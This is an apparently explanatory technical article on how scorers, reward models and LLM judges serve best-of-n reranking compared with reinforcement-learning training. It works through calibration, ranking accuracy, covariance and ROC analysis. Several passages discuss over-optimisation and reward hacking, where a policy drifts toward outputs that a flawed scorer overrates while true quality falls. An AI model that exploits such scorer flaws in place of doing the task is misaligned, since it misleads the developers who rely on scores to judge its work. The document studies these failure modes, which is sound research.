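# What makes a scorer good for reranking outputs, and what makes it good for training on them

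## What is a scorer, and in what two ways is it used?

A language model given the same prompt several times will usually produce different outputs, some better than others. A scorer is any system that assigns a number or a verdict to an output. It may be a neural network trained on human preferences, a second language model acting as a judge, or a short program that checks the final answer. The true reward is the quality that the scorer's builders want it to track, such as correctness or helpfulness. Most scorers track it imperfectly.

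Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reranking, they sample several finished outputs for one prompt, score each and keep the best, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores as rewards and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists both uses for the same reward model. Writers in this field call the language model the policy, written π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over outputs y for each prompt x.

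### Kinds of scorer

The most common learned scorer is a reward model trained on preferences. For example, an annotator reads two summaries of the same article and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model (Bradley and Terry, 1952) turns such choices into scores. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that the first output is preferred at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen summary scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

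An outcome scorer learns from single outputs labelled right or wrong, and predicts the probability that a whole solution is correct. The method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled them by the final answer alone. Such labels mark some solutions with bad reasoning as correct, just as a pupil can "simplify" 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and still get the right answer, 1/4.

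A process scorer rates each step, and a good one would mark the crossing-out as an error. Developers combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution by taking their minimum, product or mean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of step label. One records whether the step is logically correct, and the other records how likely the solution is to succeed from that point. A correct step doesn't necessarily make success more likely.

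An LLM judge is a language model with instructions for grading. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, in which the judge must compare two assistants' answers, ignore their order and length, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A judge can also rate one answer at a time, which suits reinforcement learning better because the training algorithm needs a number for every output. A rubric makes the grading standard explicit. For a question about a medicine, it might give one point for naming the main side effect and another for giving the correct dose, and the judge adds up the points. If the rubric omits something important, the total will be misleading even if the judge applies the rubric carefully.

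When a task has a checkable result, a program can score the output. An answer checker compares the final number with a reference answer, and unit tests run code on chosen inputs and check what it returns. These programs can be wrong, though people often treat them as ground truth. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and that checkers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses. Programs can also differ in strictness. For programming problems, *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds scorers that range from one that accepts everything, through ones that use only the public tests or only the private tests, to one that uses both.

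### One prompt, two uses

Suppose the policy samples sixteen solutions to the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", to which the answer is 24, and an outcome scorer gives each solution a number between 0 and 1. Four solutions are correct and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.55. One wrong solution omits 360 itself from the divisors, answers 23 and scores 0.87. The other eleven are also wrong, and each scores below 0.40, the average of all sixteen scores.

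Best-of-n, the standard form of reranking, samples n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Here n is 16, and the user receives the solution that scored 0.91. The near miss scored 0.87, so it isn't returned. If it had scored 0.92, the user would have received a wrong answer. In either case the policy is unchanged, so the scores on this prompt don't affect the outputs for the next one.

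In training, all sixteen scores count. A policy-gradient algorithm first turns each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the output did than a baseline. With the group average as baseline, the best solution has an advantage of 0.91 − 0.40 = 0.51 and the wrong answer 23 has 0.47. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

advantage × ∇ log π(y|x),

where the second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more probable. Outputs with a positive advantage gain probability and those with a negative one lose it. The wrong answer 23, harmless in best-of-16, therefore gets almost as strong a push upwards as the best solution. Each update is small, but the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating runs over many batches of prompts.

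The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. If an answer checker gives four outputs a reward of 1 and twelve a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.25.

- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, compares each output with the mean of the others. A correct solution gets 1 − 3/15 = 0.80 and a wrong one 0 − 4/15 = −0.27.
- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation, here 0.43. The advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out this case of a checker with 0/1 rewards.
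- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the text, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also clips the update: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set margin in the favoured direction, the objective gives no credit for moving it further.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function, which saves the memory and computation needed to train another large network. But *OR Else* (2026) observes that the advantage estimate then depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. If all sixteen solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal.

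Many training recipes add a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved from a reference, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training maximises the average of

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over the training prompts, with λ setting the price of drifting away. The penalty is optional. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, has no such term in the objective that Liu and colleagues list for it.

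Scores have other uses at inference time, when a finished model answers prompts. In rejection sampling, the scorer accepts or rejects each candidate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a version that submits a randomly chosen accepted candidate and counts the attempt as a failure if there are none. Some authors use "rejection sampling" as a synonym for best-of-n. Others use it for a training method, described by Lambert, in which developers sample outputs, keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on those. Scorers can also guide step-by-step search. In beam search, for example, a process scorer rates unfinished solutions, and the search extends only a fixed number of the most promising ones.

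### Measures of a good scorer

Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that the scorer puts in the right order. The divisors example has 4 × 12 = 48 pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, and the scorer orders 45 of them correctly, or 94 percent. In the other three pairs, the answer 23 outscored a correct solution.

Best-of-n needs a stricter measure, because one bad output at the top spoils the result. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise accuracy and best-of-n accuracy, which requires the scorer to rank one preferred response above three rejected ones. A scorer that gets each comparison right 90 percent of the time would pass this test only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent. A related measure is top precision, the share of the scorer's highest-rated outputs that are actually good. It is one half for the top two solutions to the divisors problem.

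The ROC curve is the usual tool for accept-or-reject decisions. It plots the share of correct outputs that the scorer accepts (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (the false positive rate) as the acceptance threshold changes. With a threshold of 0.8, the scorer above accepts two of the four correct solutions and one of the twelve wrong ones. At 0.5, it accepts all four correct solutions and still only one of the wrong ones. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the area under the curve as the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. This is the same as ranking accuracy over correct-wrong pairs, so it is again 94 percent here.

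A scorer is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are correct, so 80 percent of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct. The Brier score, one common measure, is the mean squared difference between the score and the actual result, coded as 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues advise treating the scores of learned reward models mainly as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

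Reward variance is the variance of the scores over outputs that the policy produces for one prompt:

Var[r] = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²], with y drawn from π(·|x).

If a policy gives two answers equally often, one scorer might rate them 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers identically, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first scorer and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues connect this difference to the speed of learning. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so comparing variance between scorers makes sense only after normalising their scores.

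Reward variance depends on both the scorer and the policy, and in practice so does accuracy. A measurement is on-policy if it uses outputs from the policy that the scorer will be used with. Public benchmarks are rarely on-policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses completions from 20 models, which adds variety but doesn't show how well a scorer can tell apart the outputs of any one model.

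### A fixed policy and a moving one

Reranking does not change the policy that produces the samples. If one in sixteen of the policy's solutions forgets 360, that proportion stays the same however highly the scorer rates them. In training, a high score makes the mistake more common in the next batch, where the scorer rewards it again. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the general problem: as the policy changes, it produces text ever further from the reward model's training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

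Reranking only partly avoids this problem. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger n also gives more chances of drawing an output that the scorer overrates. But best-of-n can only pick from n outputs of the unchanged policy, whereas training can change the policy so that a rare output becomes common.

*WebGPT* (2021) reports an early comparison of the two uses, in a question-answering model that could browse the web. Starting from a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations, OpenAI's researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of n sampled answers (best-of-n) and to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 samples to the largest imitation model's ordinary answers 68 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning brought only a slight gain, and combining it with best-of-n was little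 better than best-of-n alone. One explanation the researchers offered is that the reward model was trained mainly on outputs from the imitation and best-of-n policies, and so may have been more reliable for selection than for training. They also noted that reinforcement learning needs tuning and best-of-n does not, so imperfect tuning may partly explain the result.

Practitioners nevertheless tend to choose scorers for both jobs by their accuracy on a benchmark. This is appealing because testing a scorer directly for training takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues could test 113 reward models as rerankers by having each one score the same stored sets of sixteen completions. They compared 17 in PPO, and each of those required training a language model. They caution that picking the top scorer on a benchmark does not ensure a good model after training.

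Replacing a poor reranker leaves the policy unchanged, but training on a poor reward alters the policy's parameters, and correcting them may require another training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measures the regret from training with the most accurate reward model, which is the percentage of the best available improvement in true reward that this choice misses. If the best candidate would have raised the true reward by 0.50 and the most accurate one raises it by 0.30, the regret is 40 percent. One ranking of scorers can serve both uses only if the same properties make a scorer good at each.

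## What does each use take from the scores: order, spacing or calibration?

The scores for a prompt's outputs give both their order and the spacing between them. If the scorer is calibrated, each score is also the probability that the output is correct. Best-of-n uses only the order, while a policy gradient also uses the spacing. Calibration matters differently to the two uses.

### Best-of-n depends only on order

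Applying any strictly increasing function to all the scores for a prompt leaves the same output on top. In the divisors example, squaring every score lowers the best solution's score from 0.91 to 0.83 and the near miss's from 0.87 to 0.76, so the user still receives the same solution. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n never compares scores across prompts. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about beam search.

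The probability of returning each output is equally indifferent to spacing. Suppose that no two outputs tie. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, so

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The scores affect this formula only through their ranks. *BOND* (2024) shows that best-of-n corresponds to maximising a KL-penalised objective in which the reward is the logarithm of an output's quantile, meaning its rank among the policy's samples. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) derives a related training objective that also does not depend on the spacing between scores.

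Some other ways of reranking do depend on spacing. Weighted voting, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* uses as a baseline, adds up the scores of all outputs that reach the same final answer. If one output answers 24 with a score of 0.6 and two answer 23 with 0.35 each, the totals are 0.6 and 0.7, and 23 wins. Squaring the scores changes the totals to 0.36 and 0.245, and 24 wins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random with probability proportional to exp(t × score). The value of t controls how strongly the choice favours high scores, and the gaps between scores matter unless t is zero or very large.

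### A policy gradient depends on the gaps

With the average score as baseline, an output's advantage equals the average gap between its score s(y) and that of another output y′ sampled from the policy:

A(y) = s(y) − E[s(y′)] = E[s(y) − s(y′)].

Transforming the scores can change which outputs training makes more likely, even when the transformation preserves their order. Suppose three equally likely outputs score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.57, so the middle output has a small positive advantage. Squaring the scores gives 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.40. The middle output now has a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability.

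Linear changes to the scores affect training much less. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies every advantage by the same constant, which is much like scaling the learning rate. GRPO cancels this effect too, because it divides by the standard deviation.

Training on preferences does not fix the constant that can be added to every score, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The gaps between scores do have a meaning under the Bradley-Terry model, where a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 4 to 98 percent. Razin and colleagues note that reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently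 sampled outputs.

How hard training pushes on an output also depends on how common the output is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* derives this for a simplified policy in which each output has its own logit (unnormalised log-probability) and changing one logit leaves the others alone. Each logit then changes at the rate π(y) × A(y), the output's probability times its advantage. An output with probability 0.40 and advantage 0.2 therefore gets a push of 0.08, twice the 0.04 for a much better output with probability 0.05 and advantage 0.8.

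### Spacing sets the speed, correlation the gain per unit of movement

Elementary calculus links the scores to the true reward r(y). Let π₀ be the starting policy, and suppose that training multiplies each output's probability by exp(η·s(y)) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π_η(y) = π₀(y) · exp(η·s(y)) / Z(η).

A larger η moves the policy further. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the optimum of the KL-penalised training objective has this form, with η equal to one over the penalty weight. Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a language model, because Z sums over every possible output, so training approaches it by gradient steps.

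Differentiating with respect to η gives

dπ_η(y)/dη = π_η(y) · (s(y) − E_η[s]),

where E_η is the average over outputs of the reweighted policy. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over outputs gives the rate at which the average true reward V changes:

dV/dη = E_η[s·r] − E_η[s]·E_η[r] = Cov_η(s, r).

At η = 0, this is the covariance of score and true reward over the starting policy's outputs, so for small η the gain in true reward is about η · Cov(s, r).

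That compares scorers at equal η, but one scorer may move the policy much further than another at the same η. For small η the KL divergence from the starting policy is about η² · Var(s) / 2. To reach a fixed small divergence κ, η must equal √(2κ) / SD(s), where SD is the standard deviation. Substituting this into the gain leaves

gain ≈ √(2κ) · Corr(s, r) · SD(r).

The spread of the true reward, SD(r), depends on the task and the policy, not on the scorer. The gain at a fixed small KL divergence therefore depends on the scorer only through its correlation with the true reward.

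To see how far these measures can disagree, suppose four equally likely outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.425. Scorer A ranks them correctly but with tiny gaps between their scores. Scorer B has wide gaps but swaps the middle two. Scorer C ranks them correctly but gives the best three similar scores.

| Scorer | Scores | True reward, best-of-2 | Covariance | Correlation | Gain at a KL divergence of 0.01 |
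|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.631 | 0.0041 | 0.98 | 0.052 |
| B | 0, 0.6, 0.4, 1 | 0.594 | 0.1175 | 0.87 | 0.046 |
| C | 0, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 0.631 | 0.1072 | 0.66 | 0.035 |

The best-of-2 column follows from the rank formula. With two independent samples, the four outputs are selected with probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, from lowest score to highest. The last column uses the approximation above.

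As a reranker, A beats B. In training at equal η, the true reward at first rises about 28 times faster with B, because B's scores have 32 times the standard deviation of A's and 0.88 times the correlation with the true reward (32 × 0.88 ≈ 28). But B also moves the policy about a thousand times further in KL divergence. Once the developers standardise the scores, A's gain in true reward is 13 percent larger than B's for the same KL divergence.

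Standardising A's scores helps only if the small gaps between them reflect real differences in reward. Suppose each score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, as it might if an LLM judge's ratings varied from one call to the next. A's correlation with the true reward would fall from 0.98 to 0.48, while B's would hardly change. Multiplying A's scores by 32 would multiply the error too. Reranking with A would also be less accurate, because errors of that size would often reverse the order of outputs whose scores differ by 0.01.

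Scorer C is the more awkward case for anyone who chooses scorers by ranking accuracy. It orders the outputs exactly as A does, so it gives the same best-of-n results at every n. Yet at a fixed small KL divergence, training on C yields less than training on B, which ranks a pair wrongly. C scores an output worth 0.2 almost as highly as one worth 1, so much of the change in the policy goes into making the poor output more likely. Standardising the scores doesn't help, because the relative sizes of the gaps are wrong and standardising preserves them.

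These comparisons apply only to the policy's first small movement. The covariance formula holds at any η, but the covariance is taken over the policy's outputs at that η, so it can shrink or change sign as the policy moves. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for soft best-of-n with each score replaced by its quantile. In their result, the true reward stops rising when its covariance with the quantile reaches zero. Policy gradients also depart from the simple exponential form because they include the factor π(y). *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that this factor can cause a common but mediocre output to attract probability and stall progress for a long time. This stall can't be predicted from the initial covariance.

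Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that doesn't require small movements. They define a proxy reward by its positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. For any new policy that produces only outputs the base policy could produce,

(gain in r) / SD(r) ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in s) / SD(s) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the average squared relative change in the outputs' probabilities. With ρ = 1 the penalty term vanishes. For a small exponential reweighting with scorer B, the bound guarantees 0.58 standard deviations of true reward for each standard deviation of score gained, while the actual figure is 0.87. The bound is lower because it has to cover every policy, including one that favours precisely those outputs that the scorer overrates.

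Developers can estimate the correlation before training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does so by sampling from the reference policy, getting both rewards for each sample and computing the sample correlation. For a language model, this requires a batch of its own outputs with trustworthy labels, which takes far fewer resources than a training run.

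The gain from fine-tuning on accepted outputs also depends on both spread and correlation. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares training on a substitute measure of success with training on success itself. The ratio of the first gain to the second equals the correlation between the two measures times the ratio of their relative spreads (standard deviation divided by mean). Suppose developers accept each output with a probability equal to its score, then train the policy to imitate the accepted outputs. The gain is then Cov(s, r) / E[s], which is 0.008 for scorer A and 0.235 for scorer B. Subtracting 0.5 from all of A's scores raises its gain to 0.275, above B's, because the worst output is now never accepted. The same subtraction would have no effect on a policy gradient.

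Setting a pass threshold also changes the spacing. Russo simulates 100 options, one with a reward reliably near 0.9 and the rest with rewards that average 0.5 but vary widely. Counting only rewards above a fairly high threshold as successes improves the true reward more than using the raw rewards, because the reliable option passes far more often. If the threshold is too high, it favours the volatile options and the true reward falls.

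### Calibration in reranking

Recalibrating a scorer usually means passing its scores through an increasing function, which can't change the output that best-of-n selects. This complicates the claim in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that better calibration leads to better selection. The paper's scorer processes all the candidates for a problem together. On AMC12, a set of competition maths problems, its best-of-64 accuracy was 58.7 percent, against 55.2 percent for the best alternative. It also had lower (better) Brier scores than comparable scorers that rate each candidate alone. But a Brier score can improve either because the scores match more closely how often answers are right, or because the scorer separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. The selection changes only if the order of the scores changes, so the extra accuracy must come from better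 separation.

Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed number. For example, a system might answer "I don't know" unless its best candidate is at least 80 percent likely to be correct. A system can also use a threshold to stop generating early. In the same paper, a version of the scorer rates intermediate answers while the model is still writing 64 solutions in parallel, and generation stops once a score passes the threshold. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best accuracy of the scorers that rate candidates separately, with less than half the tokens. Developers can tune such a threshold on held-out problems, so the scores need not be true probabilities, but a given score must mean about the same thing on every prompt. Raw scores from preference-trained reward models are not guaranteed to meet this requirement, because of the arbitrary shift for each prompt.

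A scorer that is calibrated on one kind of task may not be calibrated on another. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) examined the answers that their LLM judge gave a probability above 0.9. On maths, general knowledge and instruction following, between 87 and 94 percent of these answers were correct. On code, only 74 percent were, so about one in four programs that passed a threshold of 0.9 would be wrong.

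Calibration also helps to divide a sampling budget between prompts. If each sample is correct with probability p, the number of samples needed for a probability C of getting at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For a 95 percent chance of at least one correct sample (C = 0.95), a prompt whose samples are each correct with probability p = 0.5 needs 5 samples, and one with p = 0.1 needs 29. If a scorer puts p at 0.3 when it is really 0.1, the formula gives 9 samples, and the chance that any of them is correct is only 61 percent. Park and colleagues found that process scorers often overestimate p, especially with weaker models and harder problems. They retrained the scorer's final layer to predict quantiles of the success probability, so that they could use a cautious estimate to set the number of samples. This reduced inference compute while maintaining accuracy.

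A budget can do without calibration if the system can check its answers as it goes. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a system with a cheap scorer and an expensive but reliable verifier. If the system knew how scores relate to success, the cheapest policy would be to verify a candidate whenever its chance of passing exceeds a threshold τ that solves

c_ver · E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ · c_gen.

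Here h is a candidate's chance of passing, c_ver is the cost of verifying a candidate, and c_gen is the cost of generating and scoring one. Suppose c_ver is 10, c_gen is 1, and half the candidates have a 90 percent chance of passing while the rest have a 10 percent chance. The threshold τ is then 0.75, so the system verifies only the better half. The expected cost of finding a correct answer is 13.3, compared with 22 for verifying everything. If the scorer gave these groups scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a system that treated the scores as probabilities and applied the 0.75 threshold would never verify anything.

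Dughmi and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm that uses only the ranking. It verifies the highest-scoring candidates and enlarges the pool until one passes. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of passing, its expected compute is at most 154 times the optimum. That guarantee is loose, but in experiments the algorithm used 2.9 times less compute on competition maths and 5.5 times less on programming than the smallest fixed budget that always succeeded.

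### Calibration in training

Many training tasks have a true reward c of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the scorer is calibrated within the prompt, so that among this prompt's outputs with score s, a fraction s is correct. Then E[c] = E[s] and E[s·c] = E[s²], and therefore

Cov(s, c) = E[s²] − E[s]² = Var(s).

All of the variance in the scores is signal. If two outputs' scores differ by 0.1, their chances of being correct also differ by 0.1.

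In one example, a prompt has two equally common groups of outputs, one correct 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Three scorers rank the groups correctly but space their scores differently.

| Scores for the two groups | Variance | Covariance with correctness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (calibrated) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 0 (overconfident) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
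| 0.6 and 0.4 (underconfident) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Training starts fastest with the overconfident scorer, which has the highest covariance even though its score gap of 1 overstates the real difference of 0.8. Calibration therefore does not maximise initial speed, although training starts slowest with the underconfident scorer. The three scorers have equal correlations because every increasing transformation of two score levels is linear. For the same reason, GRPO's standardisation would give them identical advantages.

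With three or more levels, calibration affects not only speed but also the gain at a given small KL divergence. Suppose three equally common groups of outputs are correct 90, 80 and 10 percent of the time. Evenly spaced scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 have a correlation of 0.67 with correctness. Calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a correlation of 0.73, so they give about 9 percent more gain at the same small KL divergence. In general, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, once a scorer has sorted the outputs into groups, no other scores for those groups correlate better with correctness than the groups' actual success rates.

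A scorer can be perfectly calibrated across a whole dataset and still be useless for both reranking and training. If a policy solves one problem 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, a scorer that gives 0.8 to every solution to the first and 0.2 to every solution to the second is calibrated overall, but it gives every output for a prompt the same score.

Calibration within each prompt also determines how quickly training improves some prompts relative to others. Calibrated scores have a variance of 0.16 on the 90/10 prompt and 0.0025 on a prompt whose groups are correct 55 and 45 percent of the time. The true reward therefore rises 64 times faster at first on the 90/10 prompt, where there is more to gain. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces the ratio to 8, so developers who want training to reflect the size of calibrated gaps have a reason to omit that division.

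Some papers use "calibration" in other senses. In *InfAlign* (2024), it means replacing each score with its quantile under the base policy, which keeps the order but discards the original spacing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calibrates the policy instead of the scorer. The policy outputs a confidence level with its answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score for that confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach to confidence expressed during the reasoning.

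Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most direct test of a calibrated scorer in training. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, gives the probability p that a solution's final answer is correct. They adjusted p to σ(a · logit(p) + b), fitting a and b to 1,024 labelled solutions by other models. When a is positive, this function is increasing, so it changes the gaps between scores but not any best-of-n choice. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

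A hundred training steps with this reward raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 72.2 to 76.8 percent on the benchmark MATH500. Training with an exact answer checker instead gave 76.9 percent, and training with random rewards gave 72.8. A second judge, which used the same model as the first but took its probability from ordinary next-token predictions, gave 75.5. On the policy's own outputs, the second judge's probabilities were off by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.074 for the first.

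The 1.3-point lead over the second judge may be due to chance (p = 0.16). The better-calibrated judge also ranked solutions slightly better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. A cleaner experiment would compare training on one judge's original scores with training on its adjusted scores, since both sets rank the outputs identically.

The judge did less well as a reward on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Its average probability on these problems was 0.28, although only 17 percent of solutions were correct. The reward in this run also included partial credit for sound early steps, and it averaged 0.73 for correct solutions and 0.41 for wrong ones. In a right-or-wrong task, the covariance of score and correctness is q(1 − q) times the difference between those two averages, where q is the share of correct solutions. The difference here was 0.32, compared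 with 1 for an answer checker. If the difference was similar within each prompt, training began with about a third of the covariance that an answer checker would have provided.

The policy learned more slowly than one trained with the answer checker. In the last ten of 50 steps, it solved 19.6 percent of its training problems, compared with 23.0 percent for the other policy. On MATH500 it finished at 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

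## What decides whether reranking finds a correct answer?

Reranking succeeds only if at least one of the n outputs is correct and the scorer picks a correct one. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that n samples include a correct output is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Coverage is the average of this chance over a benchmark's prompts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that thousands of samples per problem from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reach 98 percent coverage on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer, levels off near 43 percent accuracy. On more than half of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that the vote did not return.

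### Ranking accuracy decides best-of-2, and the highest scores decide the rest

For two samples, ranking accuracy is exactly the right measure of a scorer. Let R be its ranking accuracy on the prompt's correct-wrong pairs. Both samples are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the scorer picks it with probability R. The accuracy of best-of-2 is therefore

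p² + 2p(1 − p) · R.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive this formula and then work out what happens as n grows. With many samples, the winner almost always has one of the very highest scores that the policy's outputs can get, so the question is how many of those outputs are correct. Suppose the outputs above some threshold include a share T of all the correct outputs and a share F of all the wrong ones. The precision above the threshold is Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)). Raising the threshold moves the scorer along its ROC curve towards the origin, where the ratio T/F approaches the slope of the curve, s. At unlimited compute, best-of-n therefore has an accuracy of

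s·p / (s·p + 1 − p).

With p = 0.3, the limit is 81 percent for a slope of 10 and 46 percent for a slope of 2. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100 percent.

Two scorers with the same ranking accuracy can have very different slopes. Suppose each scorer gives only high or low scores, and best-of-n chooses at random among ties. A strict scorer gives the high score to 5/9 of the correct outputs and 1/18 of the wrong ones. A lenient scorer gives it to all the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones. If ties count as half, both have a ranking accuracy of 75 percent.

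| n | Strict scorer (slope 10) | Lenient scorer (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 8 | 71% | 46% |
| 16 | 79% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 81% | 46% |

A scorer with lower ranking accuracy can do better still when n is large. One that gives the high score to 30 percent of the correct outputs and 1 percent of the wrong ones has a ranking accuracy of 64.5 percent. At n = 2 it selects a correct output 36 percent of the time, less often than either of the other two scorers, but this rises toward 93 percent as n grows.

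Dorner and colleagues also give the accuracy for any n from 2 upwards:

1 − n(1 − p) · ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

The integral runs over the wrong outputs, from the highest-scoring (F = 0) to the lowest-scoring (F = 1). For each one, the bracket is the probability that another sample scores lower, and raising it to the power n − 1 gives the probability that all the other samples do. A bracket of 0.9 contributes 0.9 at n = 2 but only about 0.001 at n = 64. So when n is large, only the corner of the ROC curve near the origin affects the integral.

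For the same reason, results at small n cannot predict results at large n. The chance that 16 samples include one of the top-scoring 0.01 percent of outputs is 0.16 percent, while 100,000 samples almost certainly include several. A developer who has tested best-of-16 therefore knows almost nothing about the outputs that would decide best-of-100,000. Dorner and colleagues prove this more generally. For any scorer with a limiting accuracy below 100 percent and any tested range of n, there are other scorers that give almost the same results throughout that range but have a limiting accuracy of 0 or 100 percent. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of being correct, accuracy can't decline as n grows, but the early results still put no useful upper bound on the later ones.

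The researchers saw scorers diverge in this way on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Language-model judges rated each solution from 0 to 10, and the score was the average of five ratings. On one question, answered by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the choice of judge made almost no difference up to n = 3 but a clear difference after that. Over the whole test set, judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small n but different accuracy at larger n. For single questions, the formulas matched the measured accuracy closely. But the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 responses they used to simulate best-of-n, so the match confirms the formulas but doesn't test whether they can be used to forecast accuracy.

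### Rejection sampling gets more from the same number of samples

Best-of-n always draws n samples and returns one of them, even if the first is excellent or all are poor. Rejection sampling, in the form Dorner and colleagues study, draws one sample at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. If the scorer is perfect and the policy is right half the time, rejection sampling needs two samples on average and always returns a correct answer, while best-of-2 is right 75 percent of the time. With the strict scorer above, accepting only high-scoring outputs takes 4.9 samples on average and gives 81 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for best-of-5.

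Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n at the same average number of samples, provided that the scorer's ROC curve is concave. The curve is concave when a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, which the ranking algorithm of Dughmi and colleagues also assumes. As compute grows, both methods approach the same limit in accuracy, which reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward may share. Consistent with the theory, rejection sampling was ahead at small budgets in tests on GSM8K and MATH500, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones.

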